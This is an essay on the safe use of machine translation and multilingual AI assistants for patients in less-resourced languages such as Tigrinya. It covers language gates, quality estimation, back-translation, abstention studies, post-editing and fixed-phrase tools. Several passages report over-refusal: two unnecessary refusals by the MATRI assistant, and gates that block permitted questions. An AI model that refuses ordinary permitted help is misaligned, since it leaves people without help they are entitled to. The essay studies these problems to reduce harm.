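AI companies mostly use lists of supported languages to set which languages an assistant may serve. The model card that Meta released with Llama 4 in April 2025 lists 12 languages, although Meta trained the model on text in 200. Meta treats other languages as outside the intended use, but lets developers adapt the model for them if they take responsibility for doing so safely. In the card for Llama 3.1 a year earlier, Meta listed eight languages and strongly discouraged developers from offering conversations in others without further training and controls.

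These cards place a duty on developers, but they don't stop the model from answering. Someone who downloads Llama 4 and asks it a question in Tigrinya will probably get a reply. The list doesn't simply follow the amount of available text, since Chinese, Japanese and Korean aren't on it. A hospital can't rely on Meta's testing for an unlisted language, although the model may still work well in it.

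Other companies publish scores by language. In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported results on a general knowledge exam that human translators had put into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Tigrinya. These scores are more informative than a list because they show how far each language trails English. But the exam is multiple-choice, so a model can get full marks in Yoruba without writing a sentence of it.

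### How language gates fail

A language gate identifies the language of a request and lets the assistant answer only if that language has been verified. Each step can go wrong.

The software may identify the wrong language, especially in a short or mixed message. Tigrinya and Amharic share a script, and people also write both in Latin letters. Suppose Amharic is verified and Tigrinya isn't, and an assistant receives 980 messages in Amharic and 20 in Tigrinya. If the software mistakes 10% of the Tigrinya messages for Amharic, the assistant answers two messages it should have blocked. If the software mistakes 2% of the Amharic messages for Tigrinya, the assistant wrongly blocks about 20, and more than half of the messages labeled Tigrinya are actually Amharic. That share grows as the blocked language gets rarer, so it is safer to let users pick their language from a list that shows each name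 in its own script.

A refusal may be useless if the user can't understand it. If the assistant tells the mother in English that it doesn't support Tigrinya, she may not know whether it has refused, broken down or told her not to worry. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, a member of a UK focus group said of automated calls in English, "I just put the phone down." Human translators should write the refusal in advance in every language that the gate might block, and include where to get help. A recording would make it usable for people who can't read.

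A blocked user may also try again in poor English. The mother might type "son breath fast medicine ok?", and the assistant could take this as a question about side effects. Its English test probably used fluent questions, so its good score doesn't apply to her. Suppose 100 parents write in Tigrinya, and the assistant would give eight of them a dangerous answer. The gate blocks all 100, and 60 of them switch to English. Of those 60, 15% get dangerous advice because they or the assistant misunderstood the other. Nine parents then get dangerous advice instead of eight, and the 40 who didn't switch get no help.

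An operator that blocks Tigrinya may never notice that users are switching to limited English, because its records show 60 conversations in a verified language. It can look for English messages that follow a block and include questions from people with limited English in its English test. If the assistant answers those questions worse than it answers questions in Tigrinya, the block is harming these users.

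### Gating by language and task

A gate based only on language can also block far too much. An assistant may be unsafe for dosing advice in Tigrinya but still able to tell the mother when the clinic opens. The table shows how two kinds of gate would treat her questions if the assistant has passed tests in Tigrinya for practical information and for recognising emergencies, but failed on dosing.

| Question in Tigrinya | Gate by language | Gate by language and task |
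|---|---|---|
| When does the clinic open? | Blocked | Answered |
| He is breathing fast. What should I do? | Blocked | Human-written instruction to get care at once |
| He vomited the medicine. Should I repeat the dose? | Blocked | Withheld, with a number to call |

Rules that approve or block an assistant by language can also permit too much. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* asked chatbots how to adjust doses for older patients with kidney disease. Almost all did better in English than in German, even though German has far more digital text than most languages. A chatbot that passed a general health test in German could therefore need a separate test for dosing.

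MATRI already limits its answers by task. It is designed not to diagnose or prescribe, its language model is instructed to avoid specific doses, and it answers the most dangerous questions with texts written by experts. The same limits apply in English, Hindi and Assamese. In a set of 781 real questions, MATRI responded with these texts 17 times. Jha and colleagues had experts review all 17 cases, and the experts judged 15 of the decisions correct and the other two unnecessary refusals.

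The assistant has to recognise the task before the gate can work, and it has to do so in its weakest language. The question about vomiting may not mention a dose, and a parent may put a practical question and a warning sign in the same message. The operator therefore has to test how well the assistant sorts questions in each language, as well as how well it answers them. If the assistant can't tell what a message is about, it should ask a short, human-written question or connect the user to a person.

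Testing also costs more. Twenty languages and five tasks make 100 combinations. Showing a failure rate below one in 20 would take 59 rated answers without a serious error for each combination, or 5,900 ratings in total, at a cost of about $54,000 at the Rwandan price. American raters would probably charge more, and every model update would add to the cost. An operator can reduce the cost by testing emergency recognition first in every language, and testing dosing advice only in languages that pass.

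## Detecting a bad translation before it is used

A language gate treats every Tigrinya sentence the same way, but a tool can also check each translation after producing it. It can then release the warning about fast breathing and abstain on the line about the antibiotic. This requires a detector, a method that flags translations likely to be harmful. Every detector misses some harmful translations and flags some good ones, and a nurse who can't read Tigrinya won't notice either mistake.

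### Quality estimation

Quality estimation software usually works like this:

1. People read thousands of sentences next to their machine translations and score each translation, often from 0 to 100.
2. Engineers train a model to predict these scores. It turns both sentences into lists of numbers and computes a score from them.
3. The hospital chooses a threshold.
4. The software scores each new translation, and the tool abstains if the score is below the threshold.

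Early methods for detecting bad translations relied on simple features of the text, according to a history by Alastruey and colleagues. The newest methods prompt a large language model to score the translation, without additional training.

The results for health text are erratic. In *Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios*, Gurav, Ranu and colleagues (2026) tested how well software judges translations of patient leaflets and public health advice from English into four Indian languages. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the software puts the translations in the same order as human raters and about 0 if its order is unrelated to theirs. With a plain instruction, the better of two Gemini models reached 0.81 in Marathi but only 0.37 in Tamil, 0.35 in Gujarati and 0.13 in Hindi. Adding scored examples and a marking guide raised Hindi to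 0.42 and lowered Tamil to −0.04. Good results on general text, such as 0.92 in Gujarati, didn't carry over to health text.

Newer and larger tests give steadier results, but the gaps remain. *IndicQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems on 12,730 translations from English into six Indian languages and into English from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala. The best system, a dedicated model named CometKiwi-XL, averaged 0.67, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.62. In Telugu, GPT-5.5 scored only about 0.26, partly because human scores for the Telugu translations varied little, which makes the translations harder to rank. The systems also tended to do better on translations into English, but a discharge page has to be translated from English.

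Kanojia and colleagues found that CometKiwi-XL ranked translations well within each language, but its average score for a language was a poor guide to the quality of its translations. The same score can therefore mean an acceptable translation in one language and a bad one in another, so a hospital would need a separate threshold for each language. GPT-5.5's average scores followed the average human ratings much more closely, although nine language pairs are too few to be sure of that.

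The other problem is that when the human score and the amount of correction disagreed, all nine systems ranked the sentences less well than others with the same human scores. Most of the clear cases were translations that people scored low even though an editor changed very little. A translation that leaves out a "not" would fit that description, and this is one of the errors a hospital most needs to catch.

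### Back-translation

In back-translation, the same system or another one translates the Tigrinya back into English, and the nurse or a program compares the result with the original English page. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 29 languages, uses this method because models are inconsistent when they judge text in less-resourced languages directly but are good at comparing two English sentences. The method's weakness is that the result depends on the quality of both translations.

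A harmful translation can look correct when it is translated back into the original language. If a system has learned the wrong Tigrinya word for "antibiotic", it may also have learned to turn that word back into "antibiotic", and the nurse will see nothing wrong. A medical term that the tool only spells out by sound can also come back intact, although the mother may never have heard it. The review of earlier research in *INVAR-Agri* (2026) gives the idiom "tit for tat" as an example of a bad translation that came back correct. It also cites a study of 52 people in which seeing a back-translation made them more confident but did not improve their translations.

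The opposite mistake happens when the Tigrinya is right but the system garbles it when translating it back, so the nurse withholds a correct sentence. Using a different company's system to translate back should make shared errors less likely, but systems trained on the same few Tigrinya texts may still have some in common.

### Physicians deciding with each method

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* compared the two methods in 2023. The researchers chose 28 sentences from six real emergency department instructions, deliberately including complex ones, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians agreed on labels for the translations and judged that nine carried at least a moderate clinical risk.

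Sixty-five physicians who didn't know Chinese first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient. Then they decided again, 35 of them with a back-translation and 30 with a quality estimation label. The label came from a model that scored translations from −1 to 1. The researchers set the label's thresholds using 125 other sentences marked by a bilingual physician. Translations that scored above 0.101 were labeled "consistent" with the original, those below 0.072 were labeled as missing significant parts, and those in between were labeled as keeping most of the meaning.

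Back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous sentences.

| Sentence | Clinical risk | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

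Over all 28 sentences, though, quality estimation helped more than back-translation. A score that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with quality estimation, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, a change that could easily be chance. Physicians with back-translation did better than those with quality estimation on bad translations but worse on good ones. Back-translation seems to have made them more suspicious, so they caught more errors but also held back more good text.

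The software might have done better on the risky translations without the physicians. If it had released only the translations labelled "consistent", 14 of the 28 would have gone out, including two of the nine risky ones. It would also have held back seven of the 19 less risky ones. Five of the nine risky translations had the middle label, and a physician who reads that a translation keeps most of the meaning may well hand it over. In a survey afterwards, the physicians most wanted a plain yes or no, an explanation of where the error was, and error categories that fit medical use. A hospital should probably give the nurse these instead of a graded label.

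The test conditions were more favorable to patients than the nurse's would be. Participants were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which could make an error seem less serious. Far more data is also available for Chinese than for Tigrinya.

### Later tests

People without medical training also find bad translations hard to recognise. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers to judge 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice, half of which contained serious errors. The participants got one of four kinds of help:

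| Help | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors highlighted in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| A language model's explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% |

Participants switched from a correct judgment to an incorrect one more often after seeing the explanations than after seeing back-translation, yet they rated the two as equally helpful. They were significantly better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones with every kind of help except the explanations.

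*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) introduces the question method, in which a language model writes questions about the English original, such as "How many times a day should he take it?" The model answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation, and a difference between the answers suggests an error. This shows the nurse which important detail to check, but the method misses errors that don't show up in the back-translation.

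*AskQE* also suggests that testing a detector on planted errors can make it look more reliable than it is. The researchers planted errors in translations of COVID-19 text into Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi and Tagalog. The average agreement between answers was 0.82 for spelling mistakes and 0.50 for changes of meaning. When translation systems had made the errors themselves, agreement fell only from 0.74 for sentences without a rated error to 0.69 for those with critical errors. Decisions based on the method were still right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a simpler back-translation score and 60–64% for quality estimation. The natural errors were all in major languages, so the results for Hindi and Tagalog come only from planted errors, which are probably easier to catch.

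*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A program flagged the 20% of 3,000 English translations whose back-translations differed most from the Pali. This caught 67% of the major errors, but only 23% of the flagged translations contained one. Another detector, based mostly on how unfamiliar the Pali wording was, caught 71% without back-translation. The test covered only translation into English, and its sample contained an unusual number of risky passages, which made the errors easier to find.

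No published test appears to have measured how many harmful errors either method catches in real discharge instructions in Tigrinya or Somali. Nigatu and colleagues used back-translation in Tigrinya, but to choose sentences for their study of errors.

### A model's judgement of its own answer

Quality estimation and back-translation both need an original to compare with. An assistant that answers directly in Tigrinya has none, so it has to rely more on the model's own signs of uncertainty:

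1. The model produces an answer.
2. The system estimates how reliable it is. It can use the probabilities the model gave to the words, ask the model for a confidence figure, ask it to review the answer, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.
3. The system abstains if the estimate is too low.

A translation tool can use the same signs, but they are poor at catching consistent errors. If a model always uses the wrong word for "antibiotic", its translations will agree with each other even though they are wrong.

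Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, found that abstention methods developed in English worked much less well in other languages. They counted a decision as correct if the model answered when its answer was right or abstained when its answer was wrong. In seven less-resourced languages, including Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, existing methods performed up to 20.5% worse than in major languages. When asked how confident it was, the multilingual model Aya-13B gave meaningful figures in major languages, but in the less-resourced ones it repeated the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so no threshold could reliably separate its good answers from its bad ones.

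To remedy this, they had the model comment on its answer in three related languages and then use those comments to decide whether the answer was true. On a general knowledge test, GPT-4 decided correctly 67.8% of the time in the less-resourced languages, compared with 78.5% in major ones. The questions had been machine-translated from English, so translation errors may explain some of the gap.

The comments can themselves be wrong. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, therefore added a check on whether to use them:

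1. The model judges its answer three times without comments. The system measures how far these judgements are from an even split between true and false.
2. The model judges the answer again with comments in each language, and the system measures how much the comments change the judgements.
3. If the comments in any language change the judgements by more than the distance in step 1, the system takes a majority vote that includes the comments. Otherwise it ignores them.

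With GPT-4o, this raised the share of correct decisions on the general knowledge test from 72.5% to 73.8%. The published figures for the new method average about 79% for Chinese, Italian, Arabic and Indonesian and 69% for Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada. That gap of about 10 points is down from about 13 with the older method. The improvement is modest and requires many extra model calls for each question.

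These percentages are also easy to misread. If a model gets only 30% of the answers in a language right, a system that always abstains makes the correct decision 70% of the time but helps nobody. A hospital should ask separately how many wrong answers and how many right answers the system withholds.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models were poor at abstaining even in English. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets with questions that have no definite answer, for example because a necessary detail is missing. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step made them abstain 24% less often on average, and some gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. On one set of medical questions, models almost never abstained when they should have.

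Newer models can abstain more when told to, but not equally well in every language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models maths problems in English, French and Greek, some of them impossible to solve. With an ordinary instruction, most models rarely abstained, though the two Qwen3 models did so on about a quarter of the problems. Models abstained much more often when warned about unsolvable problems. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 then recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly gave up on more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English. Under the ordinary instruction, however, Qwen3 had done better in Greek than in English. Adapting a model to a language also increased both correct and unnecessary abstentions in that language.

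Researchers are training models to abstain. *EARS* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for abstaining on an incomplete request and for asking a useful follow-up question. That would suit a worried parent's first message. But it is unclear how well such training carries over to less-resourced languages. The experiments in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), for example, used only English and fairly small models. *Twin Worlds* (2026) still describes reliable abstention as difficult, although it bases that view partly on *AbstentionBench*.

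### Why the same detector leaves more harm in some languages

Suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 15% of good ones. In one language, 200 of 1,000 translated sentences are harmful. The detector flags 160 of these and 120 of the 800 good ones. The tool releases the remaining 720 sentences, of which 40, or 5.6%, are harmful.

In another language, 500 of the 1,000 sentences are harmful. The same detector misses 100 of them and passes 425 good sentences, so 19% of the 525 sentences the tool releases are harmful. The detector is just as accurate in this language, but readers are less safe because it lets through the same fraction of a larger number of harmful sentences.

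In general, if a share q of sentences is harmful, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the harmful share of the released text is:

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The table adds two harder cases. In the first, the detector is also less accurate, as the evidence above suggests it often would be. The second uses the 92% error rate that Martos and colleagues found for sections of Somali instructions and assumes the detector works as well on sections as on sentences.

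| Harmful before checking | Harmful ones caught | Good ones flagged | Released, out of 1,000 | Harmful among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 720 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 525 | 19% |
| 50% | 60% | 25% | 575 | 35% |
| 92% | 80% | 15% | 252 | 73% |

The hospital can compare the last column with its error limit. If going without a translated sentence does 30% as much harm as acting on a harmful one, releasing the sentences the detector passes makes sense only in the first two cases. If a telephone interpreter is available and the figure is 10%, it makes sense only in the first case. So a detector can make a mediocre translation tool usable, but not a very bad one.

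Checking each sentence separately also leaves gaps in the page. In the first case, the detector passes 72% of sentences, so if its decisions were independent, only about 14% of six-sentence pages would pass in full. Of those, about 29% would still contain a harmful sentence. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figures would differ, but most families would get a page with at least one sentence missing.

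### Setting a detector with few labelled examples

Quality estimation needs labelled examples for training, and Sindhujan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, notes that it performs unreliably in languages that have few. A hospital can't train its own model, but it can test existing detectors with a few hundred examples:

1. Take 200 sentences from the hospital's own discharge pages and translate them with the tool it plans to use.
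2. Have two bilingual raters mark which translations are harmful.
3. Run every available detector on all 200 and save the scores.
4. Use half of the sentences to choose a detector and its threshold.
5. Apply them unchanged to the other half, and count the harmful sentences missed and the good ones flagged.

The last step needs new sentences because a threshold nearly always looks better on the examples used to choose it. The threshold should also be chosen separately for each language. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) warns that models which match sentences across languages vary too much between language pairs for any one model to be reliable for all of them.

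A test this small gives only a rough estimate. If 20% of the translations are harmful, the second half contains about 20 harmful ones. A detector that catches 16 of them seems to catch 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. At 56%, the harmful share of the released text in the first example would be 11.5% instead of 5.6%. A detector is easier to test when more of the translations are harmful. If half are, the same amount of work gives 50 harmful examples, and catching 40 narrows the range to between 66% and 90%. The hospital should use the lower end of the range in its calculation.

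Planted errors are an easy way to reject a detector before this test. A native speaker can take a correct Tigrinya sentence and remove "not", change the dose or swap the medicine. Only a detector that catches these changes is worth testing further, and it still has to pass the test on natural errors, because those are harder to detect.

A short list of English terms that the tool consistently mistranslates, such as "antibiotic", can also help detect bad translations. It can't find new errors, so it works best alongside another method.

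Two detectors together catch fewer extra errors than their separate results suggest. In the Pali test, back-translation caught 139 major errors and the score based mostly on unfamiliar wording caught 147, but 128 of these were the same errors. Together they would have caught 158 of about 207, or 76%. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been about 90%. Withholding a sentence whenever either detector flags it also withholds more good text, so the hospital has to test the combination as a single detector.

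When human raters are scarce, a language model can produce the labels. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a competitive detector on labels from GPT-4o, but only for Chinese to English and English to German. In Tigrinya, the labelling model could miss the same errors that the translation system makes, so the final test still needs human raters.

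The hospital should repeat the test after each update to the translation tool. Between updates, a bilingual reader can check a random sample of the sentences the detector passed to measure directly what share of the released text is harmful. If the hospital can't find anyone to label a test set, it should apply the error limit as if the detector catches nothing.

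## Giving partial help through human review, fixed phrases and warnings

If a detector flags the Tigrinya line about the antibiotic, the mother still needs to know how to give it. A translator can correct the line, but the hospital has to find one working at midnight. Phrases translated in advance are available at any hour, but they cover only the situations the translator foresaw. Most hospitals will need both, and will have to do much of the preparation before the family arrives.

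### Post-editing by a professional

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of post-editing in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*. They took 20 free-text discharge instructions, averaging 75 words, from a Boston children's hospital and produced three versions of each in six languages. ChatGPT-4o wrote the first alone, a professional translator corrected ChatGPT's text to make the second, and a different professional translated the English from scratch for the third.

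Twelve professional translators, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, all bilingual, scored the versions from 1 to 5. They saw the English original but did not know how each version had been made.

| Language | ChatGPT-4o alone, compared with professional | Post-edited, compared with professional (overall quality) | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
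| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower (2.4 and 3.6 for overall quality) | Higher (3.9 and 3.6) | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar (3.6 and 3.5 for overall quality) | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Simplified Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Much lower | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

Raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Somali was the only language in which they chose the professional version more often, by 42.5% to 38.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Armenian, they chose ChatGPT's unedited text 5% of the time.

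The result for Bengali is surprising because researchers usually class it as a language with little digital text. This is another reason to test each language instead of predicting quality from the amount of data.

ChatGPT's Somali translations were among the worst, yet translators spent only about four minutes correcting each text, compared with 11 for Armenian. The mistakes may have been quick to fix, but the translators may also have accepted sentences they would never have written themselves, since the post-edited Somali scored below the professional version on adequacy and fluency. Brewster and colleagues mention over-reliance on machine output as a risk of this kind of review. A hospital could check for it by planting a few known errors in the drafts and seeing whether its translators remove them.

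The main results pool the three groups of raters, so they show little about where the groups disagreed. Brewster and colleagues suggest that translators may care more about completeness and grammar, while clinicians and caregivers care more about the medical meaning. The Somali scores fit this idea. The post-edited text matched the professional version on meaning, severity and overall quality, which all three groups rated, but fell short on adequacy and fluency, which only the translators rated. We therefore can't tell whether clinicians and caregivers would have rated adequacy and fluency more leniently.

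Individual raters agreed only moderately in five languages, with coefficients from 0.50 in Arabic to 0.61 in Somali. Agreement was higher in Armenian (0.77), perhaps because the gap between the versions was so obvious.

Post-editing saves less money when the machine's draft is worse. The study gives no prices, but if a translator charges by the minute, post-editing would cost about 42% as much as a new translation on average, and 86% as much in Armenian.

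These times also leave out the wait before a translator starts. If a page normally spends three days in a queue, saving 10 minutes of work won't get it to the mother tonight, but post-editing could shorten the queue for everyone. In eight hours of uninterrupted work, a translator could finish about 68 of these short texts by post-editing and 29 by translating from scratch.

Of the options that start from machine output, post-editing by a qualified translator removes the most risk, and US law requires this kind of review for a discharge page. The remaining risk is uncertain because average scores don't show how many dangerous errors the translators missed. A hospital can't use post-editing when it can't reach a qualified translator, which for Tigrinya may be most nights.

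### Phrases translated in advance

A phrase tool contains sentences that human translators have already put into each language. A nurse who doesn't know Tigrinya can choose a sentence in English and know what the patient will read or hear. Adding a language requires a translator but no training data, so this approach is especially well suited to less-resourced languages.

Ordinary phrase tools are slow to use because doctors have to search menus or keywords, according to *Can Speech-Enabled Phraselators Improve Healthcare Accessibility?*. Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues (2019), in *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings*, describe BabelDr, a tool from Geneva that tries to fix this:

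1. The doctor selects the main complaint and the patient's language and gender, then asks a question aloud in French.
2. The software looks for the closest match among about 25,000 prepared sentences. "Is your temperature high?" becomes "Do you have fever?"
3. The doctor sees the matched sentence in French and approves or rejects it.
4. If the doctor approves it, the patient sees and hears the human translation, and answers with a gesture.

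The software can still misunderstand the doctor, but the mistake appears in French, where the doctor can catch it. The tool supported Tigrinya from early on, and in 2017 Tigrinya was among the 10 languages for which Geneva University Hospitals most often called interpreters.

To test the tool, 12 doctors each used it to interview two Arabic speakers who were acting as patients, one with a bladder infection and one with kidney pain. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in all 24 interviews, although four doctors also listed other possibilities for the kidney case. The median interview took about 14 minutes for one case and 17 for the other. A telephone interpreter in Switzerland cost 3 francs a minute, so a 17-minute call would have cost about 50 francs.

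Half of the doctors felt constrained even though the conditions were favourable. Both illnesses were common, the researchers had preset the tool for lower back pain, and the "patients" had learned their symptoms from a list. The bigger limitation for the mother is that patients mostly answer yes or no. She could confirm that her son has a fever, but she couldn't ask what to do if he vomits the medicine.

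There is less evidence from real emergencies. *Overcoming Language Barriers in Paramedic Care With an App* (Müller, Schröder and Noack, 2023) describes German paramedics' use of an app with 600 phrases in 18 languages. Professional interpreters translated and recorded the phrases, and the app works without a network connection. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), the paramedics rated communication 2.8 on average with the app and 3.5 without it. They rated it very difficult in none of the 17 rated missions with the app and in 31 of the 112 without it.

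Part of that difference may come from which patients got the app. While it was available, the paramedics met 35 patients with a language barrier and used it with 22. In eight of the other cases, they decided that treatment or transport couldn't wait, and four patients spoke a language the app didn't have. Paramedics also stayed on the scene six or seven minutes longer when they used the app, though this too could be chance. So a phrase tool seems to suit urgent situations that leave a few minutes to talk, but may be too slow for the most critical ones. The app's 18 languages did not include Tigrinya or Somali.

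Both studies concern conversations. Fixed phrases could suit discharge pages even better, because so much of their text repeats, as the template-heavy Seattle sample showed. A hospital could start with 50 sentences about doses and warning signs, about 600 words in total. A translator working at the average speed of the professionals in the Boston study would need about two and a quarter hours to translate these into one language, and a second translator could then check the translations.

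The sentences need some care:

- Blanks should take only numbers, as in "Give __ ml, __ times a day, for __ days."
- The medicine's name should appear as it does on the label, next to the Tigrinya explanation, so that the mother can match it to the bottle.
- Tigrinya wording can depend on whether the reader or the child is male or female, so some sentences need several versions. The German app also has different versions for patients and for parents of sick children.

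The nurse can still pick the wrong phrase, type the wrong number, or settle for a phrase that nearly fits. Another nurse can catch the first two mistakes by reading the English.

### Dividing the page and simplifying the English

Different parts of a page can be translated in different ways. The nurse can use machine translation for the directions to the clinic and send the dose and warning signs to a professional translator. If 60 of the page's 240 words are about doses and warning signs, the translator would need about 14 minutes for them at the Boston speed, instead of 54 for the whole page.

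*Beyond translation* proposes sorting clinical content by risk. It allows AI translation with basic checks for low-risk content such as scheduling. For routine discharge instructions, which it rates as moderate risk, a clinician or other staff member should verify the translation, and staff should record the tool and language used. It requires a professional interpreter for high-risk conversations, such as those about consent or the end of life.

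The middle category is too broad for the boy's page. It puts an antibiotic dose in the same class as general advice about rest, and it requires a bilingual check only "if feasible". It also relies on teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. This helps find misunderstandings, but the nurse can't follow the mother's explanation without an interpreter. If an interpreter is on the line, the mother may not need the machine translation tonight.

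It makes more sense to sort individual lines. Anyone who reads English can do this, but they should look for medical instructions hidden in harmless text. "Finish everything in the bottle" might appear in a paragraph of general advice, but it affects how long the boy takes the antibiotic. Each line that goes to a translator should also make sense on its own. "Stop it if he gets a rash" doesn't, because the translator can't tell what "it" means.

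If the translator's lines won't be ready tonight, the page should have a visible gap containing a sentence that a person has written in Tigrinya, such as "An interpreter will phone you about the medicine before 9 a.m." The hospital then has to make that call. The first dose may be due before then, so staff can give it in the department and show the mother how.

Simpler English is easier for both people and machines to translate. The Boston instructions were short but needed the reading skills of a 16- to 18-year-old. In *Beyond translation*, results were weaker in Russian, probably because clinicians wrote long sentences with several clauses and unusual words. A nurse could replace "Return for tachypnoea or inability to tolerate PO" with "Bring him back at once if he breathes fast. Bring him back at once if he vomits everything he drinks."

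Simplifying the English takes a few minutes, or no extra time once the hospital has rewritten its templates. It works for any language, and it also helps parents who read English. But it can't make up for a word the tool is unable to translate, as the Tigrinya experiments with reworded English showed. A clinician should also read the simplified version, since shortening a sentence can remove a condition that matters.

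### Printing both languages, and helping people who do not read

Printing the Tigrinya beside the English takes almost no extra effort and lets later readers check for mistakes. The mother's cousin might notice that the word for insecticide is wrong, or an interpreter could go through the page by telephone the next day. Numbered lines make this easier, because the mother can say her question is about line 4 even if she can't read the English.

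She can also compare the digits herself if both columns use the same numerals. If the English has a 7 and the Tigrinya has a 10, something is wrong. This check catches only some errors. It would have missed Google Translate's change of 5 pounds to 5 kilograms, because the digits matched.

A two-column bilingual page protects the family only if someone who reads both languages sees it in time. If the first dose is due at midnight and the cousin doesn't visit until Sunday, the hospital shouldn't count on the cousin's check when it sets its error limit. The page is still much better than the Tigrinya text alone, which even the next doctor may be unable to check.

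Some people speak Tigrinya but don't read it, so even a perfect written translation wouldn't help them. Both phrase tools can play their sentences aloud. The German app uses recordings by interpreters, which avoids errors a synthetic voice could introduce in a language with little recorded speech. A hospital could put recordings of its standard warnings online and print a code for each one on the page, so the mother can play them again at home. She'll need a phone and a connection to do that, so the nurse should play them once before she leaves.

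Pictures can show simple facts, such as when to take a medicine, with a sun for the morning dose and a moon for the evening one. *Enabling Nurse-Patient Communication With a Mobile App* cites work by cultural advocacy groups in favour of adding pictures, sound and video to text. In Geneva, patients can now answer some of the doctor's questions by pointing to pictographs. Instructions that depend on a condition are much harder to draw. A picture of a child breathing fast doesn't make clear whether his mother should return to hospital or expect the symptom to pass, so it needs a recorded sentence to explain it.

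For doses, a demonstration may be the best substitute for words. The nurse can draw up the antibiotic, mark the right level on the syringe, and watch the mother draw up a dose herself. This takes a few minutes, needs no translator, and removes much of the risk of a wrong dose. The nurse still has to explain when to stop the antibiotic and when to come back.

### Whether warnings work

A notice that a page was machine-translated is the cheapest safeguard, and the easiest for a hospital to overvalue. It is useful only if it leads readers to question the lines that may be wrong and gives them a way to act on their doubts. A general notice can't direct readers to those lines, and many notices don't include instructions for what to do next.

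Nobody seems to have given some patients a machine-translated page with a notice and others the same page without one, then compared what they did at home. The closest evidence is the test with 65 physicians described earlier. Labels on individual sentences helped them rely on machine translation more appropriately, but no method caught every error, as Medical Xpress (2024) also reports. This only weakly supports giving patients a notice, because the physicians got a label for each sentence and could compare it with English they understood, whereas the mother would get one notice for everything.

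There is also some reason to expect that patients will trust the text despite a warning. *Beyond translation* cites a review in which patients often felt reassured by AI interpretation even when it was imperfect, while clinicians worried about errors. A patient relieved to see her own language may not give much weight to a warning in small print, and nothing in fluent text will remind her of it.

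A notice can also do harm if it leads people to ignore a good page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 families each receive a machine-translated page and 25 of those pages contain a dangerous error. An uncaught error counts as 1 unit of harm, and going without the page counts as 0.30 units.

| What the families receive | What they do | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | All 100 follow the page | 25 |
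| A notice | 10 put the page aside, 90 follow it | 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 |
| A notice with a number to call | 10 put it aside, 20 call and get a correct version, 70 follow it | 3 + 17.5 = 20.5 |

On these assumptions, the notice alone makes things slightly worse, because the families who put the page aside lose more than they gain. The benefit comes from the telephone line. If nobody who speaks Tigrinya answers it, the results in the third row will be the same as those in the second.

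A notice is worth printing if readers can act on it. A person should write it in Tigrinya, in large type, and it should name the lines that matter most and explain what to do, such as "A machine translated this page. Before you give the medicine, call this number and ask for Tigrinya." A hospital can check whether this works simply by counting the calls. If it hands out 200 such pages and gets two calls, it should treat the text as unchecked and set the catch rate close to zero.

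Honesty is a separate reason for the notice, because the mother has a right to know where the page came from even if knowing doesn't make her safer. But like consent, a notice doesn't justify releasing a page that fails the error limit.

### Hospitals that use translation tools

St James's Hospital in Dublin shows why hospitals want these tools. It hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, according to *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026). The vast majority had to come in person, usually for less than an hour. In July 2026, the hospital was asking companies to quote for a translation tool.

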